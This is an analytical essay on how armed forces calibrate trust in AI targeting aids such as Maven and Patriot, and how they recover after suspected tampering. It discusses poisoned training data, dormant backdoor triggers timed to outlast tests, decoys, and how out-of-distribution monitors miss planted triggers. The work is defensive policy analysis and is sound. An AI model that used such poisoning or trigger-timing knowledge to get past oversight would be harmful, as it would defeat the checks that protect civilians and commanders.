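Replacing Claude took the Pentagon about seven months. A unit that begins to doubt its targeting software may likewise have to keep using it for a while, or work without it. Armed forces can prepare for that, and they have ways to return a repaired system to service. More trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it, though advocates often describe these measures as building trust.

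A useful measure makes people rely less on a bad system as well as more on a good one. The explanations in Dzindolet's camouflage experiments led students to rely more on the aid even when that was unwarranted. Telling people an aid's reliability worked better in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, though a wrong figure would mislead them.

### Records, tests and training

In May 2025 the US cyber defence agency CISA, the National Security Agency and partner agencies abroad issued guidance on protecting the data that AI systems use. They advised organisations to record where data came from, sign authorised changes digitally, and use checksums, short codes that no longer match if anyone alters a file. These measures could expose an enemy who moved a building from the no-strike list to the target list, unless the enemy could also forge the signature. They would not help if a developer had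 collected a poisoned web page before computing the checksum, which would then show only that the false data had not changed.

Checksums would not have protected the school in Minab, because nobody had tampered with its entry. Some old records already carried alerts, and commanders reportedly approved those targets anyway. A date or an alert is more likely to change the outcome if approving an old record takes extra work. For example, the software could block the request until someone has looked at a recent image.

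A record of origin would have been more useful in the case of the Chinese ship. Headquarters could have seen that a chatbot had produced the claim, then found and withdrawn every report that repeated it. Since 8 September 2026, the Pentagon has required teams that use AI in software development to keep a similar record of the models, versions and significant datasets involved, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rule also treats AI-generated code as unverified, but it does not cover intelligence reports or target lists.

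Adversarial testing, in which testers attack a system as an enemy would, helps operators only if they learn the results. Patriot's tests had revealed misclassifications before 2003, but the Army did not include them in its training. A similar gap may exist today. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common the problem is, and some were at an early stage.

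Operators also need to know the conditions under which an accuracy figure holds. The Air Force's experimental program still estimated its accuracy at 90% after testers had switched its sensor. A warning that the program had not been trained on such images would have given an operator good reason to ignore that figure. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, suggests measuring how often a model's inputs fall outside its training data. This measurement could be used to issue such warnings automatically, but it would be less useful against a planted trigger or a good decoy, because the image might not register as unusual.

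Training can cover people's weaknesses as well as the machine's. In the opinion article *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023) cite road-safety research in which drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the car in front. They want operators to learn about this tendency and commanders to monitor operators as well as the AI, much as air forces regularly assess aircrew. The evidence from Patriot is less encouraging. Crews still made errors like those in Iraq after the Army began teaching them to question the system's labels. But the Army had barely lengthened the training, so this was a weak test of the idea.

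Exercises should include wrong and corrupted outputs, but the right number is hard to choose. If an aid errs in 2% of cases, a trainee who works through 100 realistic cases will see about two errors, too few to learn much from. If the instructor includes 20 errors instead, the trainee gets more practice but may overestimate how often the aid fails. Instructors could run both kinds of exercise and tell trainees which one matches the real error rate.

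### When a cell can check only 15 targets

Suppose a targeting cell normally clears 100 proposed targets a day, then learns that an enemy may have altered its classifier. The staff can check 15 by hand. Twenty of the day's proposals are false. A full check catches 90% of false targets and a hurried one catches 30%, and neither rejects a real target. Thirty of the proposals have support from a source the suspect software never touched, such as a drone crew that watched a launcher fire, and only one of those 30 is false.

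| What the cell does | Strikes that day | False targets struck | Proposals left waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks 15 at random and strikes only those that pass | about 12 | 0.3 | 85 |
| Strikes the 30 with independent support, and checks 15 of the others | about 41 | 1.4 | 55 |
| Gives all 100 a hurried check | 94 | 14 | 0 |
| Checks 15 at random and strikes the other 85 unchecked | about 97 | 17 | 0 |

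In the last two rows, weaker checks keep up the pace, but about one strike in six hits a false target. The first row nearly eliminates such strikes but also gives up most strikes on real targets. Using independent sources is a much better compromise, but two reports that both rely on the suspect classifier are not independent and would put a proposal in the wrong group.

The commander will not know that 20 proposals are false. If the alarm is false and the classifier is sound, the cell will give up most of a day's strikes through caution, for little benefit. However, the legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies to each target separately, and a shortage of checkers is a reason to strike fewer targets.

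Deferring proposals is only a short-term solution. At 85 a day, the cell would have a backlog of 850 after ten days, which would take just over eight weeks to check. Checking all 100 proposals each day would take nearly seven times as many staff. The commander therefore has to decide which targets to drop and which to defer. Fixed sites are usually better to defer than mobile launchers, which may have moved by next week. Such a rule could have given someone time to look at a recent picture of the Minab school, though it would have conflicted with the White House's wish for an overwhelming first day.

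Fifteen may also be too high. The 18th Airborne Corps used 20 people with Maven for work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. If those 20 had to go back to the old methods, they might manage about 1% of the work. A written manual procedure cannot replace the missing people, and those who remain may have lost the skill, as Patriot officers had. A unit could measure its real figure by switching the aid off for one day a month and counting the targets its staff clear properly.

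Isolating the affected part of a system keeps the rest usable only if the staff know which part is affected. At Natanz, workers apparently took centrifuges apart when the sabotage was in the control system. If a targeting cell's records show which proposals used the suspect classifier, it can keep working on the others; otherwise it has to suspect all 100 proposals.

Someone also needs clear authority to halt an engagement or the system itself. On the *Vincennes*, an officer called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised a hand and carried on. But a rule that is too easily triggered would often halt a system that is working properly. In the earlier example, such a system produced an anomaly on 5% of days, so stopping after a single anomaly would halt it about 18 times a year. Stopping only after anomalies on two successive days would halt it about once a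 year, if the anomalies were unrelated. One option would be to let any analyst hold a single target, and to let the head of the cell disconnect the classifier after a second successive day with an anomaly.

### Bringing a repaired system back

The first step is to find the cause, because it determines what needs repair and which other systems may be affected. If the cause is poisoned data, developers can retrain the whole model without that data or try to make the existing model "unlearn" it. A 2024 UK government concept note describes full retraining as expensive and the cheaper methods as less reliable at removing the data's influence. Unlearning can also damage a model, and an enemy might provoke unlearning for that reason. According to the note, experimental methods were too uncertain for uses that could kill people, but they may have improved since 2024.

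Testers should then use fresh data that nobody involved in the repair has seen, and search separately for hidden triggers. After that, the force can run the system in parallel with its analysts. The system makes proposals, the analysts make their own decisions without seeing them, and someone compares the two. Software companies often test new versions this way.

Parallel running takes time. With 15 manual checks a day, the cell would need 20 days to compare 300 cases, which is more than half of the 38-day period in which US forces struck 13,000 targets with Maven's help. If the aid was right in 92% of the cases, its true accuracy could still be about three percentage points higher or lower, even assuming the analysts were always right. An enemy who had left a trigger dormant could also wait until the trial was over to use it.

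Civil aviation can wait longer before returning a failed system to service. After two crashes, regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX worldwide for 20 months, which cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to Christianson and colleagues. Faulty sensor readings had led the flight-control software to push the aircraft into repeated dives. Airlines could fly other aircraft in the meantime, whereas a military unit may have no other targeting system.

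Returning the aid to service in stages would let the unit regain some of its benefit earlier. The aid might first sort images, then propose military vehicles far from civilians as targets, and only later propose buildings in towns. Each stage should end when the aid has met an agreed error rate, not on a fixed date, and the aid should go back a stage if it does worse. Nobody appears to have published a trial of this sequence for targeting software.

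Patriot's history shows how a partial restriction can go wrong. While launchers were on standby, an officer gave an order meant only to prepare them, but it allowed one to fire. Crews therefore need to rehearse each restricted mode before using it. The Air Force took control of every Patriot shot in 2003 and still had it in 2017. No public account describes a test that Patriot could have passed to end this control.

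### Pfaff's case for judging the whole arrangement

Most of these measures assume that trust should follow reliability. In *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), Pfaff, who directs a research department at the US Army War College, accepts this standard for software that classifies enemy vehicles, because people can in principle check the answer and retrain the model. He thinks it works badly for plans and for predictions of what an enemy intends, because the best available plan may still fail and one based on a coincidence in the data may succeed. Benk and Sokol objected to calibrated trust on similar grounds.

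Pfaff adds that a better machine can make overall results worse if people stop paying attention and lose their skills. He cites the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI is often most dangerous when it is most reliable. This can happen, but only if checking deteriorates faster than the machine improves. Suppose an aid is wrong 20% of the time and people catch 80% of its errors. Uncaught errors then make up 4% of its outputs. If the error rate falls to 10% but people stop checking, that share rises to 10%. If the error rate falls to 1%, the share is only 1%, even with no checks.

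He therefore proposes asking how well people, software, data and procedures together fit their task. That means asking whether the arrangement shows people the relevant facts, produces plausible explanations and corrects itself after feedback. Wood (2026) argues in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that trustworthiness also depends on purpose, so the same lethal drone may be trustworthy to an army fighting another army and untrustworthy to peacekeepers. Wood suggests that soldiers should act as "handlers" of opaque systems, getting to know how a particular system behaves as people do with working dogs. A software update could make some of that knowledge obsolete.

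Minab strongly supports Pfaff's approach. The failure arose from how the parts of the system worked together. An analyst's note never reached the target database, and some staff expected Maven to catch old records. A reliability test of Maven's image recognition would not have revealed either problem.

Fit is harder to test than accuracy. Anyone can count wrong labels, but two officers may disagree about whether an explanation was plausible, and officials who want to keep a system can always call it a good fit. In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff concedes that one of his measures, how well an explanation guides action, may be subjective because it depends on how much risk a commander accepts. A full assessment of a decision would also come too late to protect anyone in a wrongly targeted building because, as Pfaff accepts, it is possible only after people have carried the decision out.

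In an exercise, a force could mix 20 records it knows to be false with several hundred real ones and count how many of the false ones reach the commander as approved targets. Airport security services already test their screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. If staff and software together stopped 18 of the 20, the true rate of catching false records would probably lie between 68% and 99%, so the force would need more cases to get a precise figure. The exercise would test the whole arrangement, as Pfaff wants, but only on questions that have a right answer.

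### What the rules require

The main public US rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still cited the 2023 directive on 16 September, and no replacement appears to be public.

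| Measure | What the 2023 directive requires for weapon systems |
|---|---|
| Training | The services certify operators, and teach them the system's limits under realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Stopping | Clear procedures for switching functions on and off |
| Retesting | Tests after later changes, to confirm that critical safety features still work |
| Monitoring of data inputs | A monitoring regime before fielding, for autonomous weapons that need senior approval |
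| Manual fallback, parallel running, staged return | Nothing specific |

The directive's definition of failure includes an "actual or perceived" loss of function and lists cyberattacks and decoys among the causes, so it covers some of the uncertainty that O'Brien warned about. The directive does not use the term "automation bias", although training in a system's limits should help to reduce that bias.

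It is unclear whether any of this applies to software like Maven. The directive covers semi-autonomous weapons that identify and prioritise possible targets, but excludes systems that are not weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. If the Pentagon agreed, analysts who use it would have a clearer right to certified training.

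Trump's memorandum also ordered standard testing methods and an AI curriculum for national security staff within 120 days. It defines "AI incident response" as everything from preparation to recovery, for both malfunctions and attacks. But the public text never uses the term again, so it orders no such response, though a classified annex may.

The unpublished US targeting doctrine, revised in April, warns forces against depending too heavily on AI output without human control, according to the Russian site Mail.ru's summary of Bloomberg's article. The doctrine also calls for clear ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but does not supply them, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

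International texts are mostly general. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and British policy for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The 2023 US-led political declaration on military AI is more specific. It says states should train the people who use or approve such systems to understand their limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. It is not legally binding.

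Rules about who approves a strike may change little on their own. In June Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told a congressional hearing in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", because the person may lack the information or time to challenge the machine. At the same hearing, Joseph Chapa, a former officer, asked for specialised training for targeting staff. The Pentagon office that helps teach the department's responsible-AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest.
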